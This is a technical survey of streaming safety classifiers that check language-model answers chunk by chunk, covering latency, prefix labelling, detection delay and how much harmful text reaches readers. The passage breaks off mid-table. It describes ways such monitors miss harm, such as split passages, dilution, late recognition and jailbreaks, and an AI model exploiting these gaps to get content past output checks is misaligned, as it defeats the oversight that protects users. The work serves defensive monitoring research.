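Seven versions of the classifier took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The ratio of that time to the model's time per token ranged from 0.024 to 0.096 for Llama3-70B-Instruct, and from 0.243 to 0.969 for a smaller model that took 9.8 milliseconds per token. The highest ratio came from a classifier with 8 billion parameters, as many as the model it was checking. Each measurement started from a text of 1,024 tokens and covered the next 1,024, averaged over 100 runs. Averages can hide occasional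 slow calls, and a ratio of 0.969 leaves very little spare time to absorb them.

For chunks, the same ratio uses the time to write the whole chunk instead of one token, which makes it gv/c, where c is the chunk size. With a 36-millisecond check and 80 tokens a second, the ratio is 2.9 for single tokens, so the classifier could not keep up. It is 0.29 for a 10-token chunk and about 0.02 for the 160-token chunk. The classifier can keep up only if a chunk has at least gv tokens, which is about 3 at this speed and 12 at 320 tokens a second. That explains why Yu and colleagues' 10-token chunks caused a backlog only at the highest speed. Chunks also have a maximum size, which depends on how long the reader will wait.

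This assumes every check takes the same time. A classifier that rereads the whole prefix will take longer as the answer grows, but the reader's supply of unread text usually grows much faster. If the fifth check in the example schedule took half a second longer than the first, that chunk would still arrive more than 25 seconds before an average reader needed it.

A sudden queue at the classifier disrupts reading more early in the answer. A three-second delay to the second check would leave the average reader with nothing new to read for 1.25 seconds. The same delay to any later check would go unnoticed, because at least 5.25 seconds of unread text would already be on the screen. When many conversations share a classifier, it would make sense to run first and second checks before later ones.

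### How people experience text that arrives in bursts

There appears to be no published user study comparing growing chunks with smoothly streamed text at the same average speed. The closest evidence on pauses comes from *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which mentions real-time safety filtering as one cause of uneven delivery. More than 70 people rated short answers printed token by token, with one pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds at the start or partway through. Removing outliers left 15,174 ratings.

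Most people tolerated a 3-second pause, but satisfaction fell clearly at 5 and 7 seconds. The length of the pause mattered more than its position. By this standard, the slow model's 3-second gap before the fourth chunk in the earlier example would be just about acceptable, and its 6-second gap before the fifth would be irritating.

The results also raise a doubt about the growth limit. The English answers had 300 to 400 characters, or about 75 to 100 tokens, so an average reader would need roughly 8 to 10 seconds to read the first half. At the fastest printing speed, 100 tokens a second, that half appeared almost at once, so even a 7-second pause in the middle would end before the reader ran out of text. If people disliked those pauses too, seeing the answer freeze bothered them even when they had enough left to read. Guo and colleagues' results can't confirm this because they combine all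 the printing speeds and pause positions for each pause length.

People may dislike large blocks of text for reasons other than waiting. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Jin and Gong (2026), in which people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line. The proposed explanation was that they felt more immersed. The effect was weaker when they needed to understand the content. A line is about as long as the first chunk or two of the example schedule, and later chunks are whole paragraphs.

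Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in their own data. To save money, compar:IA sometimes answered a repeated question with a stored answer, chosen at random instead of a new one. Stored answers typically appeared in full in 0.3 seconds, while new answers to the same questions took 4.3 seconds. The 265 texts that visitors judged in both forms won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Visitors also called the faster version less complete and more superficial, although the words were identical.

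That comparison is between streaming and near-instant display, and the example schedule falls between the two. At 80 tokens a second, its first four chunks appear over about two seconds, then the second half of the answer arrives in one block two seconds later. Nobody has tested whether people would judge this answer more like streamed text or more like text displayed almost instantly. The result suggests that a developer shouldn't assume the display has no effect on readers' judgments just because the reader never has to wait.

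A simple remedy is for the software to type out each chunk at a steady pace after the classifier passes it, instead of showing it all at once. The developers of compar:IA tried something similar by splitting stored answers into about 15 pieces with short delays between them, but a software fault shortened the delays. Zhou and colleagues tested several speeds on 297 people and found 600 words a minute the most comfortable, ahead of 160 and 6,000. That speed also led to the highest ratings of the text's quality, though the effect was small.

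When text is displayed at a steady 600 words a minute, or about 13 tokens a second, the display speed replaces the reading speed in the limit on chunk growth. With a model writing 80 tokens a second, each chunk can still be about six times the size of the last. However, the 310-token answer takes 23 seconds to appear in full instead of four, which would annoy anyone who wanted to skim it or copy the end. The classifier finishes checking the whole answer when only about 50 tokens are on the screen, so if the last check fails, the system can still withhold text that passed earlier checks but hasn't been displayed.

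## How well can a classifier judge an unfinished answer?

A classifier that judges finished answers well can still misjudge the same answers while they are being generated. Li and colleagues measured the difference by training several ordinary classifiers on complete answers and testing each in two ways. In the first test, the classifier read the whole answer once. In the second, it reread the answer after every new token, and the answer counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of tokens, between one and ten.

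The largest of these classifiers, with 7 billion parameters, passed 93% of harmless answers when it read them whole but only 63% when it read them token by token. Reading token by token, it also caught more of the harmful answers, 98% instead of 92%, because it flagged far more answers overall.

Researchers often summarise such results with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags). Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for harmless answers. The 7-billion-parameter classifier's macro F1 fell from 92.75 to 78.60 out of 100, and three smaller classifiers lost between 3 and 10 points.

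Some of the loss comes from frequent checking, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. But a classifier trained on finished answers also performs worse on individual fragments.

### Why fragments confuse an ordinary classifier

Suppose someone asks how burglars get through locked doors, and the answer begins "The first thing to know about most door locks is", which is about as long as the first chunk of the example schedule. The answer might go on to recommend a better lock or explain how to pick a cheap one. A classifier trained only on finished answers treats these ten words as a complete answer. It may flag them because burglary is a common topic in harmful answers, or pass them because nothing in them is harmful yet.

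Classifiers judge an answer better as they see more of it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on the first 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of each answer. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how well the classifiers' scores ranked harmful answers above harmless ones. On their data, a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.04. With the first 30% of each answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their AUPRC on complete answers. For four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10%.

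This result isn't directly comparable with Li and colleagues', which looks much worse, because the two experiments measured different things. AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a classifier can rank fragments well and still flag far too many of them. Mishra and colleagues also didn't run a system that stopped answers. They tested each length separately, so their results don't include the false alarms that accumulate when one answer is checked repeatedly as it grows.

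A threshold chosen for full answers can work badly on very short texts. Llama Guard, the most accurate of the five classifiers tested on complete answers, flagged almost everything when it had the user's request but none of the answer. Its AUPRC was about 0.05 at that point, about 0.78 with 30% of the answer, and 0.885 with all of it.

This matters most when the first chunk is small. Ten tokens are less than 10% of any answer longer than 100 tokens, so for most answers the first check covers a smaller share of the text than the shortest fragments in that experiment. By the fifth check of the example schedule, the classifier has 310 tokens, the length of many complete answers.

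### Three ways to label a prefix

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on prefixes as well. The developer then has to decide how to label a prefix such as the opening of the door-lock answer, which is harmless on its own but may come from an answer that later turns harmful.

The simplest choice is to give every prefix the label of the full answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic. They began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow and block. A language model used it to write requests with harmful and harmless answers, and the researchers varied these with translation, rewording and known jailbreak techniques. They then trained a classifier to predict, after every token, whether the full answer would be harmful. The training loss, which the classifier learns to make as small as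 possible, is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_k is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading k tokens. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier close to the language model it started as, and λ sets the weight of this term.

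The natural choice for p_k is s_k, the classifier's score after token k. A system can't undo its decision to stop an answer, so one high score can end the answer even if the next score would have been low. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the running maximum, p_k = max(s_1, …, s_k).

Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. On its own, the third score would add a loss of only 0.11, but under the running maximum the third position still counts as 0.6 and adds 0.92. A brief spike therefore raises the loss at every later token, much as a reader would lose the rest of the answer if the spike blocked it.

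The running maximum makes training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token gets a correction. The researchers solved this by starting with the direct scores and gradually switching over:

p_k = (1 − ω)s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, learns to find the point where an answer turns harmful. To label a training answer, its developers had several language models continue it from each prefix, and a classifier for finished answers judged the completed answers. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a larger model judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what would come next. The developers labeled tokens harmful from the end of the first prefix that failed both tests, and labeled earlier tokens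 safe.

The second test is needed because some models write harmful continuations of almost anything. If a user asks for burglary instructions, nearly every continuation of the door-lock opening might be harmful, even though the opening itself contains nothing a burglar could use. The larger model should pass the opening, and the classifier then learns to pass it too.

The harm-predicting classifier from Kavumba and colleagues, called StreamGuard, also learns from sampled continuations, but it keeps the uncertainty. Its target for a prefix is the average harm of the ways the answer is likely to continue:

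V(x, y_≤t) = E[O(x, y_≤t + continuation)]

Here x is the request, y_≤t is the answer up to token t, O is a judge that scores a completed answer from 0 to 1, and E is the average over likely continuations. Nobody can score every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues sampled four from each of four language models and averaged the 16 scores. The complete answer keeps its actual label.

The table shows how each method would label the door-lock opening if 4 of 16 continuations were fully harmful and the other 12 harmless.

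| Training method | Label if the actual answer turned harmful | Label if it stayed harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Turning point | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast from continuations | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In principle, a classifier trained on full-answer labels also learns to forecast whether an unfinished answer will turn out harmful. Kavumba and colleagues object that these labels mark even "I" or "The" as unsafe when they begin a harmful answer. This is true of a single answer, but the classifier trains on many. Suppose a share q of the training answers that begin with a given prefix are harmful, and the classifier gives that prefix a probability p of harm. Its average loss on the prefix is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q.

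A classifier trained on full-answer labels makes forecasts that reflect the mix of answers in its training data. If half of the training answers that open with a remark about door locks are harmful, it will score that opening at about 0.5, even if hardly any such answers are harmful in real use. StreamGuard's forecast instead reflects what particular models tend to write and how a particular judge scores it.

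### How well the three methods work

Anthropic tested its output classifier together with one that checked requests, so the results describe the whole system. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model with both classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of types that were not in the training data, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the amount of computation by 23.7%.

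Those figures date from January 2025. An earlier, stricter prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and the rate fell only after the researchers added more examples of harmless content and reset the thresholds. They didn't report how many tokens the output classifier needed before it stopped an answer, which would be the most useful figure for designing growing chunks.

The evidence on timing is better for the other two methods. The Qwen developers had people mark the first sentence that became unsafe or controversial in each of 813 answers. They asked for sentences because people rarely agree on the exact token. In about 86% of the answers, the classifier's first flag fell inside the marked sentence. The developers required two flagged tokens in a row so that a single odd score wouldn't count. Across standard tests, the classifier scored about two points lower than the version that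 reads finished answers.

Kavumba and colleagues compared the two classifiers on the same 813 answers. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence.

| Classifier, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard flagged about 22 more answers on time than the other classifier. The two had almost the same false-alarm rate, 4.5% and 4.6%, on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, so StreamGuard didn't get this result by flagging everything.

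The test is easier than it sounds. The marked sentence was the first sentence in 91% of the answers, so very few turned harmful late. A flag raised before the marked sentence also counted as on time, even if the request alone had triggered it.

The forecasts also depend on how the developer makes them. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of answers when a single small Llama model wrote all the continuations, but for 85.9% when a single small Qwen model did. Using the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised the on-time rate to 95.1% and false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the least harmful lowered the on-time rate to 82.5% and false alarms to 4.1%. These choices therefore affect how cautious the classifier is even before the developer sets a threshold.

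The number of labelled prefixes mattered much less. Across eight labelling patterns, some with far fewer labels than others, the on-time rate stayed between 92.4% and 93.5%. This suggests that training a classifier for a growing schedule doesn't require a label at every token.

### How much of the answer a trained classifier needs

Li and colleagues' own classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, gives the clearest evidence that suitable training closes the gap. It uses the same base models as most of the ordinary classifiers they tested, so the comparison isolates the effect of training fairly well. The 7-billion-parameter monitor, checking token by token, reached a macro F1 of 97.45, compared with 78.60 for the ordinary version. The monitor's two smaller versions also scored above 95.

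The researchers trained the classifier on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every word. A language model first labelled each sentence. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then labelled content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful, but not words such as prepositions. Only about a third of the words in harmful answers were labelled harmful.

During training, the monitor scores each token and also judges the complete answer. The loss has a part for each task and a third part that penalises contradictions between them:

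L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

L_tok measures errors on single tokens, L_hol measures errors on the whole answer, and α and β are weights. If c_hol is the score for the whole answer and c_tok is the highest score of any token, then

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

A penalty during training pushes the monitor to give at least one token a high score when it judges the whole answer harmful. If the whole answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If one token also scores 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Without the penalty, the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 97.91 to 92.53. After training, the developers remove the part that judges whole answers, since a live system doesn't have the whole answer until the end.

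The monitor stopped harmful answers after seeing an average of 18% of the text. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, or roughly 550 tokens, so 10% is about 55 tokens and 18% is about 100. In the example schedule, token 55 is in the third chunk and token 100 is in the fourth.

Yu and colleagues trained their classifier on prefixes that end at the end of a sentence, where their system also runs its checks. Their dataset, StreamSafe, has 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful answers, they took more prefixes from around the first sentence with evidence of harm, to give the classifier many training examples of where harm begins to show. They trained first on complete conversations, then on a mixture of complete and partial ones.

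The classifier caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, averaged over five test sets, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point. The one-sentence results varied much more.

| Test set | Caught within one sentence | Caught within two sentences | Share of answer read before the flag | Approximate tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSafe | 54.55% | 89.75% | 9.00% | 16 |
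| BeaverTails | 76.34% | 83.50% | 26.69% | 23 |
| WildGuardTest | 83.45% | 88.73% | 4.67% | 22 |
| XSTest | 89.74% | 92.31% | 7.15% | 20 |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.43% | 98.34% | 18.73% | 21 |

The last column is calculated from the researchers' averages, so it is approximate. On WildGuardTest, for example, early stopping saved an average of 451 tokens. If that was 95.33% of the answer, the full answer had about 473 tokens and the classifier had read about 22 of them.

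On all five test sets, the classifier flagged answers after an average of roughly 16 to 23 tokens, which is within the second chunk of the example schedule. It needed nearly the same number of tokens on BeaverTails as on WildGuardTest. The percentage in the fourth column is almost six times as high for BeaverTails because its answers are much shorter.

To measure how much training on prefixes helped, Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete answers only. On WildGuardTest, this version caught 53.87% of harmful answers within one sentence, compared with 83.45% for the version also trained on prefixes. On StreamSafe, adding prefixes to the training raised the one-sentence rate only from 49.90% to 54.55%, but it raised the two-sentence rate from 66.92% to 89.75%.

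StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and the harm often emerges gradually, so many of its first sentences probably contain too little evidence for any classifier to judge. The other classifiers in the comparison did even worse, catching between 8% and 48% of the harmful answers within one sentence. WildGuard-7B caught 48% but also flagged 45% of the harmless answers. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, caught 19%.

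*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also found reasoning harder to judge. The classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 examples that included the model's reasoning. Reasoning text is informal and loosely organised, and a model may consider a harmful plan before rejecting it. Systems that show reasoning therefore probably need a larger first chunk than those that show only the answer.

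### Reading the request instead of the answer

A classifier can also appear to catch harm early by judging the user's request and ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their classifier did this. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, so that it could distinguish them only by their content. It got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

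The cause was in the training data, where all but 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. The classifier could therefore do well in training by judging from the request alone. In use, it would flag refusals and sensible explanations along with harmful answers whenever the request sounded dangerous.

Mishra and colleagues' results show why the request is a poor guide to whether the answer will be harmful. Seven language models answered the same 6,000 requests, about half of which were labelled as malicious. Only 509 requests led any of the models to give a harmful answer, and only 18 led all seven to do so. When four of the trained classifiers judged from the request alone, more than half of what they flagged was safe.

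Lenin and colleagues corrected their classifier with 106,043 new answers, pairing each safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same request. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly, for example with a caveat or a refusal. The researchers generated the harmless and harmful parts separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. They then averaged the parameters of the original and corrected classifiers. The average F1 score on six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%.

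Two earlier attempts had failed. In one, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe twins. That halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Accuracy on the paired test rose sharply to 88%, but the average F1 score barely changed. The researchers think the classifier had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

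A classifier can get a good early-detection score without understanding the opening of the answer if most harmful answers in the test set follow an obviously dangerous request and turn harmful at once. This weakens much of the evidence for early detection. The risk of relying on the request is greatest with a ten-token first chunk, because the request may be longer than the text the classifier must judge. A paired test on ten-token prefixes would help show what the classifier relies on. It would have to leave out pairs whose first ten tokens are equally harmless, since no classifier could tell those apart.

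### Predicting the rest before blocking

*FreoStream* uses a variant of escalation. If the first check flags a partial answer, the same small model runs a second check with an added set of trained parameters. In the second check, the model writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue, reasons about whether the whole answer would be harmful, and gives a verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. To train the second check, the researchers cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o write the predictions. Another model compared these predictions with the real continuations, and the researchers discarded those that didn't fit.

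One test of the system used GPT-4o to write the answers and the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream as the starting classifier. On requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, the average rate of wrongly refused answers fell from 28.37% to 7.20%. The success rate of jailbreaks also fell, from 17.18% to 12.51%.

Fewer jailbreaks succeeded because the fast classifier was trained further, not because of the second check, which can only cancel flags. Removing the second check raised wrongful refusals to 28.71% and left jailbreak success about the same, at 12.03%. When the researchers removed the extra training instead, wrongful refusals stayed low at 7.11%, but jailbreak success went back up to 17.10%.

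With gated release, the system would have to hold a flagged chunk while the second check ran. The second check can run to 1,024 tokens, which would take more than three seconds even at 320 tokens a second. If the first chunk were flagged, the reader would see an empty screen until the check finished. But only flagged answers would be delayed, and a few seconds' wait is better than blocking a harmless answer.

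### Checking the first chunk

None of these studies tested a classifier on exactly the first ten tokens of an answer. Yu and colleagues' one-sentence results come closest, because their sentence chunks averaged about 10 tokens. Sentences in FineHarm's harmful answers average about 20 words, or 26 tokens, so "within one sentence" can mean very different amounts of text. Yu and colleagues' range of 55% to 96% is only a rough guide to the first check, and probably optimistic, because their classifier reads to the end of a sentence, whereas a ten-token chunk often stops in the middle of one.

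A low detection rate at the first check is only weak evidence of a poor classifier, because a harmful answer can begin with harmless text. If the first ten tokens are "The first thing to know about most door locks is", the classifier should pass them even if the answer later turns harmful. Under gated release, the classifier needs to flag each harmful chunk when it arrives.

Forecasting is therefore less valuable here than in a display-first system, where the classifier must warn before the harm begins. A gated system can wait for harmful text to appear because it checks each chunk before displaying it. This favours turning-point labels, which teach the classifier to pass a harmless opening. Forecasts would still help when harm builds up over several chunks that each look acceptable when released.

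The first check can also have its own threshold, which the developer should set using ten-token prefixes, because their scores may be higher or lower than those of finished answers. The developer can reasonably require a higher score to stop an answer at token 10 than at token 30, because a borderline answer will be checked again with three times as much text, after the reader has seen only seven or eight words.

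A larger first chunk would also help, though more with some kinds of answer than others. On StreamSafe, a second sentence, or about ten more tokens, raised detection from 55% to 90%. The benefit would be much smaller on Safe-RLHF, where one sentence was enough to detect 96% of harmful answers.

Developers can also train the classifier on prefixes that end where the schedule places its checks. Yu and colleagues took their training prefixes from the same kind of position as their checks. For the example schedule, that would mean training on prefixes of 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310 tokens, with extra examples of the shortest. Nobody appears to have trained a classifier this way.

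Very short answers need separate treatment. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the whole answer may be "Yes, that's fine", which could be dangerously wrong. Lenin and colleagues required their stopping rule to work on harmful answers of only one to three tokens, because a rule that requires a long run of high scores would never stop them. In a growing schedule, such an answer ends before the first chunk is full, so the system should mark the text as complete when passing it to the classifier and apply the threshold for finished answers.

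## How much harmful text can still reach the reader?

Gated release can still show the reader harmful text. Exposure is the number of harmful tokens shown before the system stops the answer. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* similarly measures exposure in video by counting the harmful frames in every chunk released before the guard acts, so a blocked chunk adds nothing.

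Exposure can have several causes:

- The classifier misses the harm.
- The harm becomes recognisable only after the system has released its opening.
- A harmful passage is split between two chunks, and the classifier never gets both parts together.
- A short harmful passage sits among so much harmless text that the classifier overlooks it. Researchers call this dilution.
- The classifier flags the text, but faulty code releases it anyway.

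The number of tokens shown is only a rough guide to the damage, because four words can contain a whole home address but reveal almost nothing if they come from the start of a recipe. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers, they instead graded each answer against a list of key facts that an unguarded model would have given.

### When the classifier recognises harm late

Suppose an answer turns harmful at token 95, but the classifier can't recognise the harm until token 110. With fixed chunks of 10 tokens, the answer passes the check at token 100, and tokens 95 to 100 are displayed. The check at token 110 flags the answer before the next chunk is displayed, so the reader sees only those 6 harmful tokens.

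The example schedule has no check between tokens 70 and 150. By token 150 the harm is recognisable, and the system withholds everything after token 70. The reader sees no harmful text but also loses 24 harmless tokens (71 to 94), or about 18 words.

Display-first release shows each chunk to the reader before the classifier checks it. With fixed chunks of 10, the check at token 110 stops the answer after the reader has seen 16 harmful tokens. With the example schedule, the answer stops at token 150, after the reader has seen 56.

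The result is different when harm appears near the start of an answer. If it begins at token 5 and becomes recognisable at token 25, the example schedule releases its first chunk before the harm is recognisable and exposes 6 tokens, whereas a 200-token first chunk exposes none.

| Harm begins / recognisable | Schedule | Harmful tokens shown, gated | Harmless tokens withheld, gated | Harmful tokens shown, display-first |
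|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 110 | Fixed chunks of 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 95 / 110 | Example schedule | 0 | 24 | 56 |
| 95 / 110 | Fixed chunks of 200 | 0 | 94 | 106 |
| 5 / 25 | Fixed chunks of 10 | 16 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 / 25 | Example schedule | 6 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 / 25 | Fixed chunks of 200 | 0 | 4 | 196 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that every token from the onset is harmful, that the classifier reads the whole prefix, and that it flags the answer at every check from the point of recognition and at none before. The display-first figures exclude the few extra tokens displayed while each check runs.

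To state the general rule, let o be the onset, r the position at which the harm becomes recognisable, and γ_k the first check at or after r. The check before it is γ_{k−1}, or 0 if there isn't one. Then

exposure under gated release = max(0, γ_{k−1} − o + 1)

exposure under display-first release = γ_k − o + 1

Under gated release, late recognition exposes harmful text only if a check falls after the harm begins but before the classifier can recognise it. That check releases the start of the harmful passage. More frequent checks therefore tend to increase this exposure, though it can never exceed r − o tokens. Under display-first release, exposure also includes harmful text displayed before the next check, so more frequent checks reduce exposure.

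The next table averages over every point in the 310-token answer where harmful text could begin, assuming the harm always becomes recognisable 15 tokens later. It excludes starting points in the last 15 tokens, because the answer would end before the harm became recognisable.

| Schedule | Onsets with any exposure, gated | Average exposure, gated | Average exposure, display-first |
|---|---|---|---|
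| Fixed chunks of 10 | 100% | 10.5 tokens | 20.5 tokens |
| Example schedule | 19% | 1.4 tokens | 73 tokens |
| Fixed chunks of 200 | 5% | 0.4 tokens | 94 tokens |

Treating all onsets as equally likely makes the example schedule look safer than it is, because harm often begins at the start of an answer, where the schedule's chunks are small. The Qwen test set described in the previous section shows this pattern. If harm begins at token 1 and becomes recognisable at token 16, the example schedule exposes its whole first chunk of 10 tokens. A 30-token first chunk would expose none of the harmful text and, at 80 tokens a second, would take only a quarter of a second longer to appear.

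*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured the delay from onset to flag on the 813 harmful answers in that test set. It compared its own classifier, ToRA, with Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingProbe. With false alarms limited to 5%, the median delay was 5 tokens for ToRA and 7 for the other two. With a limit of 1%, the median rose to about 8 tokens for ToRA, 12 for SingProbe and 17 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Part of that 17-token delay may come from Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of waiting for two flagged tokens in a row.

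A threshold that prevents false alarms can delay detection and so expose the reader to more harmful text, even if the classifier eventually catches the answer. If an answer is harmful from its first token and the delay is 7 tokens, the classifier can recognise the harm at token 8, in time for the first check in the example schedule. With a delay of 12 or 17 tokens, the first ten tokens are already on the screen by the time the classifier can recognise the harm.

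Training also affects the delay. In a small pilot, a version of ToRA trained without another model's labels for where harm began caught 85.0% of the harmful answers, slightly more than the final version's 83.6%, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. An ordinary detection score would rank the slower version higher because it ignores delay.

A classifier can also keep exposure low by flagging answers too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first token with explicitly risky content in 300 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the largest version of Li and colleagues' monitor tended to flag the answers before that token, possibly because they reacted to keywords. On answers that turn harmful partway through, Lenin and colleagues found that their original classifier first raised a flag a median of 40 tokens before the harmful text began. Exposure figures are therefore hard to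 interpret without false-alarm rates.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged harm late in one study and early in the other, probably because the test answers differed. When harm begins in the first sentence, a classifier has little opportunity to flag it early. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a test set, SingStreamBench, that includes answers with a long harmless opening before the harmful part.

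SingStreamBench labels the sentence where harmful text begins, not the exact token, because its developers consider single-token labels unreliable. Exposure measured on real answers with these labels is therefore accurate only to about a sentence, which is longer than the 6-token difference between the two gated schedules in the first worked case.

### When the classifier misses the harm

Large chunks look much worse if the classifier sometimes misses harm it should recognise. Suppose tokens 151 to 310 are all harmful, and each check has a 10% chance of missing this. The example schedule checks that stretch only once, and a miss releases all 160 tokens, so the average exposure is 16 tokens. Fixed chunks of 10 tokens give the classifier 16 chances to catch the harm. If its misses are independent, the average exposure is only 1.1 tokens. To match that, the single check in the example schedule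 would need a miss rate of about 0.7%.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, though. A classifier that can't recognize a procedure as dangerous will probably miss it at every check. In that case, both schedules expose an average of 16 tokens. Real classifiers probably fall between these extremes, and nobody appears to have measured where. Capping chunk size is a sensible precaution because it limits how much text a single miss can release.

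In the video study, harmful test videos showed an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81 without any defence, and 0.91 when a strong model checked every chunk. About 90% of the videos then showed no harmful frames, so the rest averaged nearly nine. A chunk has about 12 frames, which suggests that when the model missed one chunk, it usually caught the next. The result probably overstates the protection somewhat, because the same model helped to decide which chunks counted as harmful.

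Some kinds of harm are also harder to catch. With escalation, where the strong model checks only suspicious chunks, average exposure was 3.89 harmful frames for videos in which the harm lay in the order of events, compared with 0.32 for pornography that began immediately. Written instructions can pose the same problem when each step looks harmless and only the sequence is dangerous.

Lenin and colleagues found that a classifier's average score can hide misses of this kind. An equal-weight blend of their original and corrected classifiers had a recall of 47.6% on answers that turn harmful partway through, while the corrected classifier alone reached 72.6%. The blend had the higher macro F1 on standard tests, 81.0 compared with 76.3, so a developer choosing by those tests would pick the classifier that misses more late harm.

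Mishra and colleagues suggest that systems still reject requests in the most severe categories before the model writes anything. Readers then see no harmful text from the rejected requests, though some of those requests would have received a safe answer. They also warn that people who know about the checks may try to evade them, so tests on ordinary answers can understate the risk.

### Passages split between chunks

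Suppose one chunk ends with "Her home address is 14" and the next begins with "Mill Lane". A classifier that reads each chunk separately may pass both, because neither contains a full address.

Growing chunks split passages less often than small fixed chunks because they have fewer boundaries. In the 310-token answer, a 15-token passage always crosses a boundary if the chunks are fixed at 10 tokens. With the example schedule, it crosses one in only about 18% of its possible positions.

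One remedy is the overlap described earlier, which lets a check evaluate a complete sentence that spans two chunks, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. The classifier can then recognise a passage that was split, but only after the reader has seen the first part. In the address example, "Her home address is 14" is already on the screen by the time the classifier can stop the second chunk.

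Holding text back also catches a banned phrase that is split between two chunks. In the blog post *Beyond Simple Forwarding*, the developer spacewander describes a system that checks each chunk, releases all but its last few characters, and puts those characters at the front of the next check. The first part of a split phrase is still in the buffer when the second part arrives, so the reader sees neither.

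Always holding back the last h checked tokens also reduces exposure from late recognition. The maximum exposure falls from r − o to r − o − h, or to zero if h is larger than the delay. Holding back 6 tokens would remove the exposure in the first worked case with fixed chunks of 10, and in the second with the example schedule.

The drawback of holding back tokens is greatest at the start of an answer. If the system holds back 6 tokens, a 10-token first chunk shows only three words. If it held back 17, the longest median delay with the 1% budget, the reader would see nothing until the second check. At 80 tokens a second, the first words would then appear after about 0.41 seconds instead of 0.16. That wait seems acceptable in a product where even a few harmful words matter.

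Holding text back works best when the developer knows how long the harmful passage can be. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, studied chatbots that answer questions from a company's private documents. They hid marker strings in the documents. A normal answer should never contain one of these strings, so if one appears, the chatbot is probably copying the documents.

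Their system makes each chunk at least as long as the longest marker and releases a chunk only after checking it together with the next. A marker therefore spans at most two chunks, and the system finds it before releasing any part of it. Under the example schedule, the same method would work for markers of up to 21 tokens, because a longer one could begin in the first chunk, fill the 20-token second chunk and end in the third.

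Harmful content in general has no maximum length. The post by spacewander assumes that unsafe content is usually local, which is plausible for a banned phrase but less so for a long procedure. Any fixed overlap will also be too short for some of the open-ended text patterns that Frost studied.

Rereading the whole prefix at each check avoids this limit but requires the extra computation described earlier. The checker can avoid rereading by storing how much of each pattern it has matched so far. Frost's *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (August 2026) describes how to do this without changing any decision.

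Each of Frost's rules has two patterns and blocks an answer once both have appeared. Take a rule that looks for the whole words "color" and "shape", and an answer that arrives in four chunks:

| Chunk | Text so far | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | For now | No | Release |
| "s " | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color " | colors color | Yes | No | Release |
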